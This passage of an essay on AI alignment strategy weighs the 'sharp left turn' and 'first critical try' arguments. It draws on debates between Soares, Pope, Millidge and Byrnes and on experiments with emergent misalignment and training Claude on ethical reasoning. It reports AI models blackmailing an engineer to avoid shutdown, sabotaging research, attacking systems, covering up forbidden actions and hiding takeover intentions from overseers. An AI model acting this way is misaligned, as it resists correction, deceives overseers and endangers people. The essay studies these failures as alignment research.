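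Theorists also disagree about what lawful reasoning is. According to coherence theorems, if nobody can reliably extract money from a system by trading with it, the system must be maximising expected utility, meaning that it acts as if it scored every outcome and picked the action with the best average score. On AXRP's podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth described looking for the scoring rule of a financial market, which ought to have one because nobody can reliably extract money from it, and eventually finding a known result in economics that even an ideal market need not behave like a single agent of this kind. A jump might therefore produce a mind that nobody can exploit but that has no single utility function. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which reconstructs arguments Wentworth had with Yudkowsky and others,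 Wentworth complains that the alignment field does not understand the most basic theory of agents. If that is right, theorists do not yet know which laws capable minds are supposed to converge on.

Even if AIs do converge on the structure that agent theory describes, the first dangerous one might not have converged very far. Soares concedes that a system need not converge far to do impressive things, since humans far outperform chimpanzees and "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense". He also thinks the first general AI may be a mess inside. The theory would best fit an AI that had fully converged, but the AI that people first need to align could have barely begun to. A theory-first researcher can reply that the AI will keep converging, so its alignment has to survive the rest of that process, and that even an approximate theory may help. That is reasonable, but it makes agent theory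 more useful for an AI's later development than for the moment of the jump.

Tests of current models give mixed evidence on convergence. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences, and that coherence increases with model size. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if improving the statement never made the model less likely to choose it. This is a strict standard, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of comparisons when it answered immediately and 59 percent when it could reason first. The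 smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 and 74 percent. Reasoning therefore improved coherence, but greater size did not.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives a more favourable summary of the wider evidence, reporting that coherence rises both with scale and with training aimed at it. For instance, developers now train models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If coherence comes mainly from such training, it is not evidence that competence alone tends to make minds coherent. A theory of coherent agents would still become more applicable to the AIs that companies build.

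Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined mistakes rather than preferences. They ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from run to run, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes. An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal should mostly show bias. On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of future AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong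 goal.

These results count against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings greater consistency, but they do not refute convergence. The measure is variance as a share of the remaining error, so it can rise even as a model gets more answers right. The models date from 2025, and Soares could say that none of them had taken the sharp left turn. But that reply creates a problem for theory-first researchers, because if minds become lawful only after the jump, nobody can check beforehand whether a theory of lawful minds will fit them.

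### Soares's review of other plans

In his follow-up essay, Soares asked which research plans would help with an AI that had taken a sharp left turn, supposing that the plans achieved their own aims. He wrote most of the review as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. His verdicts came out roughly like this:

| Verdict | Plans |
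| --- | --- |
| Attack part of the problem | About three lines of research that MIRI supported; natural abstractions; perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
| Might add a little safety if other research solves the problem | Current interpretability; concept extrapolation |
| Assume the problem away or try to avoid it | At least nine, including truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, AI services and political agreements |

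Eliciting latent knowledge is an example of what Soares calls assuming the problem away. The plan is to train a second system that reports what the main AI knows, so that developers can spot the first signs of deception and train them out. Soares objects that this works only if capabilities grow through slow, steady training. After a sharp left turn, the AI might think in concepts that the second system cannot read. If the second system kept up, it would have gone through the same jump, and developers would have to keep it honest as well.

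He makes a similar objection to truthful AI. Keeping a system truthful through the turn means keeping it directed at a chosen concept, and truth is much harder to define than diamond. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on the proposal, replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He did not yet understand that part clearly enough to work on it, and thought society might cope better with the problem if it had institutions for truthful AI.

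Eric Drexler's AI services plan divides work among narrow systems so that no single system becomes a general agent, which avoids the problem instead of assuming it won't arise. Soares expects that such systems would either be too weak to matter or contain a general agent.

The charge of assuming the problem away convinces only readers who already believe in the sharp left turn. A researcher who expects capabilities to keep coming from ordinary training disagrees with Soares about the facts rather than ignoring a problem. Soares acknowledges that some people don't believe in the sharp left turn, and says he would like to hear why.

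Soares credits Wentworth's work on natural abstractions with addressing the problem directly. Wentworth suspects that the concepts useful for understanding the world are fairly objective, so very different minds will arrive at the same ones in a common format. Someone who understood that format could find a concept such as diamond in an unfamiliar mind and perhaps aim the mind at it, even after its thinking had changed. Natural abstractions would therefore help with the gap that the theorem about world models leaves open, because even if capable minds want different things, shared concepts would at least give people a way to specify what those minds should want. Soares nevertheless thinks the key hypothesis is wrong in the way that matters and does not expect the research to succeed. He also lamented that Wentworth was by then mostly working on something else.

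Soares likewise credits some theorists whom MIRI supported, including Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, with studying confusing aspects of thought that bear on the problem. But he expected such research, at the pace of the previous decade, to take "a century" to yield an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed. His main forecast was that any research path he thought might work would take too long.

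So Soares, the best-known advocate of the sharp left turn, doubts that researchers can find the theory in time, which makes f very small. He supports doing the research anyway because very few people are trying. Fifty researchers might find a breakthrough that three to six would miss, and he would be more hopeful about a hundred largely unrelated attempts, even if each looked unlikely to succeed. This is a good argument for trying many approaches, but it does not favour agent theory in particular. Soares found it slightly more plausible that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, would succeed wildly enough to let people aim one of the first AGIs than that natural abstractions would, though he rated both as very unlikely.

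Delaying theory may be riskier than delaying other alignment research, because one theoretical result often has to exist before anyone can state the next problem. *A note about differential technological development*, a short dialogue, considers delaying alignment research in general. One character proposes waiting until the danger is closer and more people want to work on it. Few calendar years may be left by then, the character argues, but far more researchers will be at work in each of them. The reply is that this assumes little of the research has to happen in sequence.

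What counts as a usable theory is also unclear. One reader of Soares's review claimed to have already constructed an agent that would eventually match human intelligence and, with one parameter set high enough, provably would not try to kill everyone. The proof assumed that the agent's initial hypotheses included a correct description of the world, and the agent needed far too much computing power to run. The reader considered these computer science problems with clear paths forward, but a sceptic would see solving them as most of the work.

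### What else could get people through a jump?

Victoria Krakovna (who posts as Vika), Varma and colleagues (2022) split Soares's argument into three claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*: capabilities will generalise to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and people will be unable to intervene, because they either do not notice the problem in time or notice it but cannot fix it. Two further claims are optional but, if true, make the danger worse: all the capabilities generalise together, and they do so in an abrupt step. Each claim offers a different place to intervene, and most of the interventions are not agent theory.

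Some of the proposed mechanisms for a jump are specific enough to watch for. An AI with a lasting memory might accumulate knowledge until it passed a critical point. Or an AI's skills might improve steadily but be held back by one missing ability, such as an understanding of its own situation and training. Gaining that ability would make all the others more useful at once. Developers could restrict an AI's memory, test for the missing ability, or study past transitions to predict the next. None of these precautions is secure. For example, an AI without a lasting memory could still leave information in the outside world and read it later.

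The same researchers also described the plan they found most promising for getting through a jump. Developers would look for a model that already had good goals and could reflect on them, and would discard candidates that showed signs of bad goals or deception. They would then rely on the model to protect its own goals during the jump, with some human help. The plan could still work if alignment techniques failed halfway through the jump. Agent theory could help developers choose the right model, but so could interpretability and the study of how capabilities emerge.

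One reader raised the serious objection that the model might keep its goals perfectly under this plan and still become dangerous, because goals that led to good behaviour in familiar situations might lead to terrible behaviour once the model had far more options. One of the researchers agreed that the plan does not address this problem, since it assumes that the model's goals are good to begin with. The plan would also fail if the model gained the ability to reflect on its goals only during the jump.

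Another alternative is a science of how neural networks learn. Its supporters accept that today's alignment techniques may fail after a jump, but think that agent theory assumes too little about future AI to make progress. Researchers can test general facts about neural networks now, and those facts would still apply after a jump if the new system were a neural network. The risk is that an advanced AI might design a successor of some other kind. Agent theory is meant to cover that case too, but this is an advantage only if such a successor appears before people have another way to control it.

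People could also prevent or slow a jump, which would undercut the claim that they cannot intervene. Soares agrees that good enough global coordination would succeed, but thought in 2022 that the world was nowhere near achieving it.

One of the researchers who refined the threat model later concluded that AI could be catastrophic without an abrupt jump, and even if alignment techniques did not stop working in the way Soares describes. It would be enough for capabilities to generalise far, for people to fail to intervene, and for existing techniques to fall short in some way, such as interpretability tools missing deceptive reasoning. Better tools of the same kind might prevent such failures. The case for agent theory is strongest if a jump makes the whole existing approach inadequate, but this researcher expected most failures to have other causes.

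## Does alignment carry over less well than capability?

Soares expects alignment to fall behind in a capability jump partly because good thinking does not favour any particular goal. He also cites the precedent of human evolution, the only process so far that has produced minds as general as ours. Critics have attacked the precedent since 2023, and by 2026 researchers had run experiments on how far alignment training carries over in real models.

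### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. As Soares tells it in *A central AI alignment problem*, our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Those drives produced offspring, so an observer might have concluded that our ancestors were devoted to reproduction. But when humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food whether or not it helped their genes.

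In the analogy, natural selection is the training process and the human mind is the trained system. An AI that behaves well during training may likewise have picked up drives that just happen to coincide with what its developers wanted. Nobody would notice until the AI could act on those drives in ways its developers didn't want.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have each replied that humans did not turn out so badly by evolution's standard. Steven Byrnes sums up their case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*: humans have not died out, most people still want children, and our descendants may yet colonise the universe. But birth rates in most countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population steady. Byrnes also points out that people who explicitly wanted to spread their genes would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. It is hard to see how anyone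 could settle this, because evolution was not aiming at anything, so there is no fact about whether humans met its goal.

### Pope's objection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the analogy should carry no weight. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learned is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans got around this through culture, which lets each generation start with some of what the last one knew.

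Pope roughly estimates that a person goes through 1.2 billion learning steps for every step of evolution, assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, and capability jumped when learning began to accumulate across generations.

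AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners, so they don't lose learning on this scale. Pope therefore sees no untapped billionfold gain that a future AI could suddenly make.

Pope also objects to the lesson about contraception. Soares treats modern people as minds that evolution trained in one environment and that then misbehaved in another. Pope replies that a brain keeps learning from its own rewards throughout life, so a modern person is the product of a new training run on new data. To repeat evolution's result, he argues, a developer would have to build one learning system inside another, leave human values out of the inner system's objective, give that system about a billion times more optimising power than the outer one, and never intervene. He thinks a failure under such an unsafe design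 is poor evidence about how safe other designs would be.

If Pope is right, there is one less reason to expect a sharp left turn, but one could still happen. He accepts that AIs could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or collecting their own training data. To predict whether alignment would survive, he looks at the record of machine learning instead of evolution. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent capability advances, and expects that none of the advances would clash catastrophically with any of the techniques. He expects some to interfere with each other, but in ways that ordinary engineering would fix. He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He is also more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, since models get their values mostly from data.

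Most of the advances on Pope's list, such as better-tuned settings and lower-precision arithmetic, make training cheaper or more efficient. Soares is worried about an AI that starts to think in new ways, so the list is weak evidence about that case.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only how people pass ideas on, not how they select and build on them. Pope expects an AI's progress in a new field to depend on fresh data from that field. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, and that published papers already contain plenty of useful data that has been badly analysed.

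### Millidge's opposite thesis

Beren Millidge reversed Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His starting point was a passing remark in a machine-learning paper about reward models, which score the output of another model during training. The remark was that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it scores. Millidge concluded that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, and gave five reasons:

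1. Reward models are small and easy to train. Often they are a single layer on top of a much larger model.
2. A judge that is unsure can assume the worst and will usually do fine. A system trying to achieve something has no such safe default.
3. Checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one, and much the same seems to be true of plans in the real world.
4. Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or not being able to get it. Few come from mistaking a bad outcome for a good one.
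5. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

He adds that people love to discuss their values, so a language model learns about them with almost no extra effort. Byrnes points out that he is firmly against making a super-plague even though he does not know how to make one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

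These are good reasons to expect an AI to understand what people value. Soares does not deny that, which is why he said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise does not treat AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want as the main obstacle. It argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than it helps acting in line with human values.

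Millidge's fifth reason draws on small children knowing what they want, but it does not follow that their parents can choose what they want. Millidge admits he does not fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent that learns partly by habit. He also warns that an AI optimising directly against a weaker reward model could find and exploit the reward model's blind spots. A capability jump would make this worse if the AI improved and the reward model did not. His argument therefore supports the conditional claim that if an AI cares about human values as it understands them, its understanding will probably do much to align its behaviour with them.

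### Autonomy and supervision

Byrnes thinks the two sides are picturing different AIs. Optimists mostly picture an AI that works with people who give feedback on each new discovery. Alignment can then keep pace with capability, because the AI gets fresh guidance whenever its options change. Pessimists picture an AI that learns by itself for a long time, with each discovery opening options that nobody considered during training.

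He illustrates the second case with a story designed to avoid Pope's objections. Ev, a demigod, designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She can't make them want fitness itself, so she gives them drives such as a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and some curiosity. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring video games indoors and taking Ozempic to alter the hunger she gave them. Their brains are basically the same as when she left. Their behavior changed because of what they had learned, without a redesign or an outside trainer.

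Unlike Ev, AI developers can watch what happens and step in. Byrnes takes this seriously but expects people eventually to build AIs that no longer need a human to check their ideas. An AI with good motives might also keep them as it learns, which he considers neither likely by default nor hopeless. Developers might also aim an AI directly at a concept such as human flourishing, which Ev could not do, but that concept would have to survive repeated major changes in how the AI understands the world, which has no precedent. Byrnes leans pessimistic, but he mentions a way around the problem, which is to give AIs social and moral drives like ours and accept whatever they come to want, as people already do with their children's generation.

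Two readers gave reasons to think developers will do better than Ev. One pointed out that she specified her goals very crudely, while language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. The other argued that goals framed as concepts hold up better in new surroundings than drives tied to the senses, such as a taste for sugar. Language models already have concepts, which DNA has little room to encode. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that AIs will turn out like Ev's humans. Byrnes answers that nobody has yet watched a system with such goals go through open-ended learning, so today's models cannot settle the matter.

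Supervision is also getting harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people will see less of an AI's reasoning while leaving it to work alone for longer.

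### Training Claude on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes did terrible things in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem in Claude 4 mainly to its safety training, almost all of which had consisted of chat. That training had worked well enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it didn't carry over well to a model that could use tools and act by itself.

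This is a small example of capability getting ahead of alignment. It also fits Pope's forecast fairly well, because an advance weakened an existing technique and engineers then largely fixed the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4 and evaluated them with three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training data in tokens (words or pieces of words).

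| Added training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This data looked much less like the tests, yet it worked as well as test-like data 28 times its size. The model trained on it also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases improved the test scores but not the audit results. That makes it risky, because it hides a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much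 more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Comparing the advice data with the test-like data does not isolate the effect of giving reasons instead of examples, because the test-like data that worked best also contained reasoning and the two kinds of data differed in other ways. The clearest evidence that the quality of the reasoning matters comes from a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

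Training on other distant material, a mix of documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. But this further training was also meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment does not show whether the benefits would last through a long stretch of training for capability alone, which is closer to what Soares has in mind.

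Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who describe the best methods they found after trying many and whose own first attempt generalised poorly. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so AIs with good test results have still seriously misbehaved elsewhere.

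### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change far more than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues gave finished models extra training, called fine-tuning, on computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The models apparently learned from the intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

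*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that is present before fine-tuning and that bad training data from four unrelated fields all draw on. When the researchers suppressed this pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added it to a model with no bad training, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 percent. The paper's explanation is that the model already has something like a villain persona, which bad examples bring out.

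Other work supports parts of this account. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned models and finds that three of the five most important attention heads, the components that move information between words, are in the same places in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. They also varied the training schedule to find models that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

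A single villain character is probably too simple an explanation, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them recommend harmful things. It leaves open why the effects are so broad. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations based on a model's internals for relying on subjective definitions.

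Pessimists can read these results as a warning that a little careless training can undo a lot of alignment, in ways nobody would guess from the data. Optimists can reply that good behaviours seem to be linked to each other, as do bad ones, so the effects of a little good training might spread just as widely.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested that idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). During a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, they mixed in a small amount of data that trained traits such as honesty and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating, the model did better than one given the same amount of training without that data. A model that practised these traits only in conversations about health also improved on unrelated alignment tests.

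The researchers then tried to make the model behave badly by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, so the extra resistance may not have come from the beneficial traits.

The results therefore count against a general rule that alignment stays narrow while capability spreads. Changes in alignment can also spread widely, for better or worse, but developers can't reliably predict how far the effects of a given piece of training will spread or in which direction.

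### Systems beyond human level

Pope and Soares disagree about what happens when an AI becomes much more capable, but most of these experiments changed the topic or setting and left the model's ability about the same. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes a little closer to testing their disagreement. In it, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. The success on larger models supports Pope's claim that techniques survive ordinary scaling. But the experiment is a long way from a test on a system that can out-think its makers, and benchmarks already existed for all ten failures.

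Kutasov and colleagues' advice data gives some support to Millidge. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data, although it misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests itself. It was better at recognising and explaining good behaviour than at behaving well, so its judgement could be used to improve its conduct. But most people can see that blackmail is wrong, whereas supervisors may no longer know which answer to reward when an AI proposes a plan whose consequences neither people nor weaker AIs can follow. Kutasov and colleagues say that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, and that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved.

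How much a result changes the value of agent theory depends on which possible future it is evidence about. In the invented example with three worlds, suppose the good results halve the chance that other methods fail in the gradual world, from 0.1 to 0.05. The gradualist's value for theory drops from 0.022 to 0.018. The theory-first researcher's value stays at about 0.064, because nearly all of it comes from the world with a sharp but solvable jump. Evidence would have to cut the chance of failure in that world from 0.9 to 0.6 to lower this value to 0.043. Theory-first researchers therefore have a reason to keep their view despite success with current models, though they should say what evidence would change it.

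Emergent misalignment and Lindsey's warning both give reason to think present methods are more likely to fail, but neither adds much to the case for agent theory. If training on bad code brings out a villain character that the model learned from human writing, that behavior depends on neural networks and their training data, and a theory meant to cover any possible mind would be unlikely to predict it. Interpretability and the study of how networks learn look like better responses, and Lindsey's team is focusing on them.

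Agent theory is more useful if Byrnes is right that the danger lies in long, unsupervised learning. Developers would then need to know which goals stay fixed while a mind revises its concepts and reflects on itself, and none of these experiments addresses that. Researchers could begin to test this now, as Pope suggested, by letting a well-aligned model learn from its own work for months and auditing it along the way. If its alignment held, or drifted slowly enough to correct, the case for theory would weaken even if capabilities jump sharply. If the model behaved well until it began to rethink its goals and then changed quickly, Soares would have better evidence than he now has from evolution.

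## What if the first serious attempt must succeed?

Letting a model learn on its own for months is a reasonable experiment only while the model is too weak to do irreversible harm. Developers may eventually build an AI strong enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and if they have failed to align it, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. The first critical try is the first attempt to align such an AI.

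Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, makes this more exact in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Until AIs have that ability, they cannot take over whatever they want. Once they have it, people's survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. The ability need not belong to a single AI:

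| Who could take over | What would have to go wrong | Can people avoid this position? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI |
| Several AIs together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, since people may need some AIs to hold others in check |
| Many AIs separately, within a short time | All of them seek power at about the same time | Harder still, since cutting off communication between AIs is not enough |
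| Many AIs separately, over a long time | All of them seek power at some point | Easier than the short-term case, since people have time to notice and respond |

Having only one try is dangerous when failure is also fairly likely. Carlsmith points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone could have poisoned it, but the chance of that is too small to be alarming. How likely failure is depends on what people can learn beforehand.

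Developers can learn a good deal from failures on weaker systems. For example, they might catch an AI attempting a takeover that it is too weak to complete, and study why it tried. But they could not survive a failure on a dangerous system and learn from it. One success may not be enough, because they could later build a stronger AI that they also have to align on the first try. And they may not know when the first critical try is happening.

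### Yudkowsky's argument

In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that most of the danger comes from the first critical try. He does not think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks it would be a hard but ordinary scientific problem if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, and he expects they would find out which ideas work within a century. He thinks developers will have neither the retries nor that much time, because about two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well.

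In his view, earlier trials are a poor substitute for retries because many problems will appear only in dangerous systems. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have started to deceive people. He acknowledges that the figure of one half is a guess made in ignorance. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee the right ones and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear.

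Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. An alignment method has to work After, but people can test it only Before. The book's online material, which a reader quotes in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, illustrates this with someone who tests whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can beat him up, so the trial shows little about what he would do with an army.

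The online material also describes a test in which developers try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to take over, then watch what it does. They would need a theory of the AI's mind to know whether the deception had worked and, to know whether the result would still hold, a theory of how minds change on the way to superintelligence. Nobody could have tested either theory in the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have a solid understanding of their work, including strong predictive theories, and that AI researchers lack that understanding.

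Some people accept the premise and respond differently. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that an iterative approach to alignment may be impossible, because losing control of AIs more powerful than people would be irreversible. It recommends measuring how hard alignment is, for instance by tracking whether methods that reduce deception keep working as models grow.

### One try without a sudden jump

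A sharp left turn would make the first critical try harder, but the argument does not depend on one. Commenting on *A non-review*, Yudkowsky wrote that moving continuously from Before to After does not remove the need to generalise from one to the other. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he illustrates this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. The line had a gap at the Ardennes, a forest that French commanders expected to delay a German army for at least three days and probably a week. In 1940 the Germans got through quickly. Their battalions arrived gradually, one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the next.

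Gradual progress can still make the first serious attempt easier, because people then have to generalise less far. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, meaning that the differences between Before and After could all be ones that don't break an alignment method. The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. If they were becoming deceptive, he thinks people would see increasingly large failures well before any model could kill everyone. Otherwise the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He admits that people might explain the failures away, but then they would have had many chances and missed them all. One reader objected that an AI capable of taking over would see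 that revealing itself early was a bad strategy.

A gradual approach might reduce the risk of catastrophe without eliminating it. One commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thought that three years of near-human AIs before superintelligence would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, similarly argued in the comments on *Irretrievability* that each new level of capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially reduce it. This preparation includes testing alignment methods on the weaker AIs and having them do alignment research. Marks thinks it helps more if the weaker AIs closely resemble the stronger ones and people have longer to work with them.

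So both sides accept that something carries over from weaker systems, but disagree about whether it will be enough. Yudkowsky's historical examples show that it sometimes isn't, but they cannot show how much will carry over in AI. A Lawfare review of the book also treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question.

### Zhu's case for zero-shot reasoning

Having only one try raises n, the chance that other methods fail, but a high n alone does not justify agent theory. Yudkowsky, like Soares, rejects the aim of proving an AI safe. Alex Zhu argued more directly for theory in 2018, after studying MIRI's agenda.

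People can usually get a complicated new plan to work after a few failures. Zhu calls this few-shot reasoning. Zero-shot reasoning would be the ability to reason about arbitrarily new and complex things with well-founded confidence that the reasoning is sound, without any failures to learn from. The name comes from machine learning, where a model performs a task "zero-shot" if it has seen no examples of it.

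Mathematicians already have something like this ability, because they can check a proof step by step however original it is. Programmers can get it too, with effort, by formally verifying each component of a program and how the components fit together. This can rule out whole classes of bugs before the program runs. Zhu wants a formal account that extends this ability to open-ended plans in the real world. It would have to cover how a limited agent should form abstractions, reason about itself and work out what would happen if it acted differently. These are largely the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

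Zhu argues that extreme caution is not enough, because even very careful people have blind spots and cannot estimate the risk from errors they have not thought of. Correct arithmetic was critically important to Intel, yet it sold Pentium processors that made mistakes in division, and it now relies on formal verification.

Suppose a plan has 20 parts, all of which must work, and its designers think each part is 99.9 percent reliable. They would expect the plan to succeed about 98 percent of the time:

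0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

Now suppose they have overlooked something in three of the parts, which are really only 80 percent reliable:

0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.50

A plan with 100 parts and the same share of weak ones has about a 3 percent chance of success. If it still had only three weak parts, the chance would be about 46 percent, so the result depends heavily on whether larger plans have more blind spots.

The designers could fix the 20-part plan through repeated attempts. If each failure exposed one weak part and they could raise its reliability to 99.9 percent, then after three failures the plan would have the 98 percent chance of success they expected. On a critical try, they can't do this because they couldn't try again after the first failure.

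The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. If the three weak parts all failed in the same circumstances, the plan would succeed about 79 percent of the time instead of 50. A shared cause of failure helps here because every part has to work, but it hurts when the parts are backups for one another. Three independent safeguards that each fail 20 percent of the time will all fail together less than 1 percent of the time. If they always fail for the same reason, that figure rises to 20 percent.

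Backups with different weaknesses are an alternative to proving every part sound. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions that might defeat several alignment techniques at once. One is deceptive alignment that emerges early in training, since an AI that already pretends to be aligned could undermine more than one technique.

Zhu gave three rough credences:

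- About 20 percent that people need a formal account of zero-shot reasoning before they can build an AI able to end the acute danger, for instance by preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence.
- About 85 percent that they need it before they can build an AI that improves itself recursively and is knowably safe.
- About 70 percent that progress on it would lead to progress on related problems, such as getting AIs to accept correction.

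An AI able to end the acute danger would probably be powerful enough to take over, so aligning it would already be a critical try. Zhu's own figures give an 80 percent chance that people would not need the theory to align it. The case for the theory rests mainly on a later stage, when each AI designs its successor. The 85 percent figure also applies to an AI that people can *know* is safe, and an AI might be safe without anyone being able to tell.

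Zhu thought theorists would probably not finish in time. Most of the progress Zhu listed, such as formal definitions of computation and information, dated from the early to mid-1900s, and at that rate the rest might take at least another century. Zhu still thought early work would noticeably improve the odds, partly because a respected and well-developed theory might persuade AI developers to hold off on recursive self-improvement until the theory was finished. But Zhu expected the work to be unhelpful if takeoff was slow, which Zhu considered about 20 percent likely in 2018. The value of zero-shot reasoning therefore depends on a fast takeoff, unlike the argument from one critical try.

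### Shah's replies

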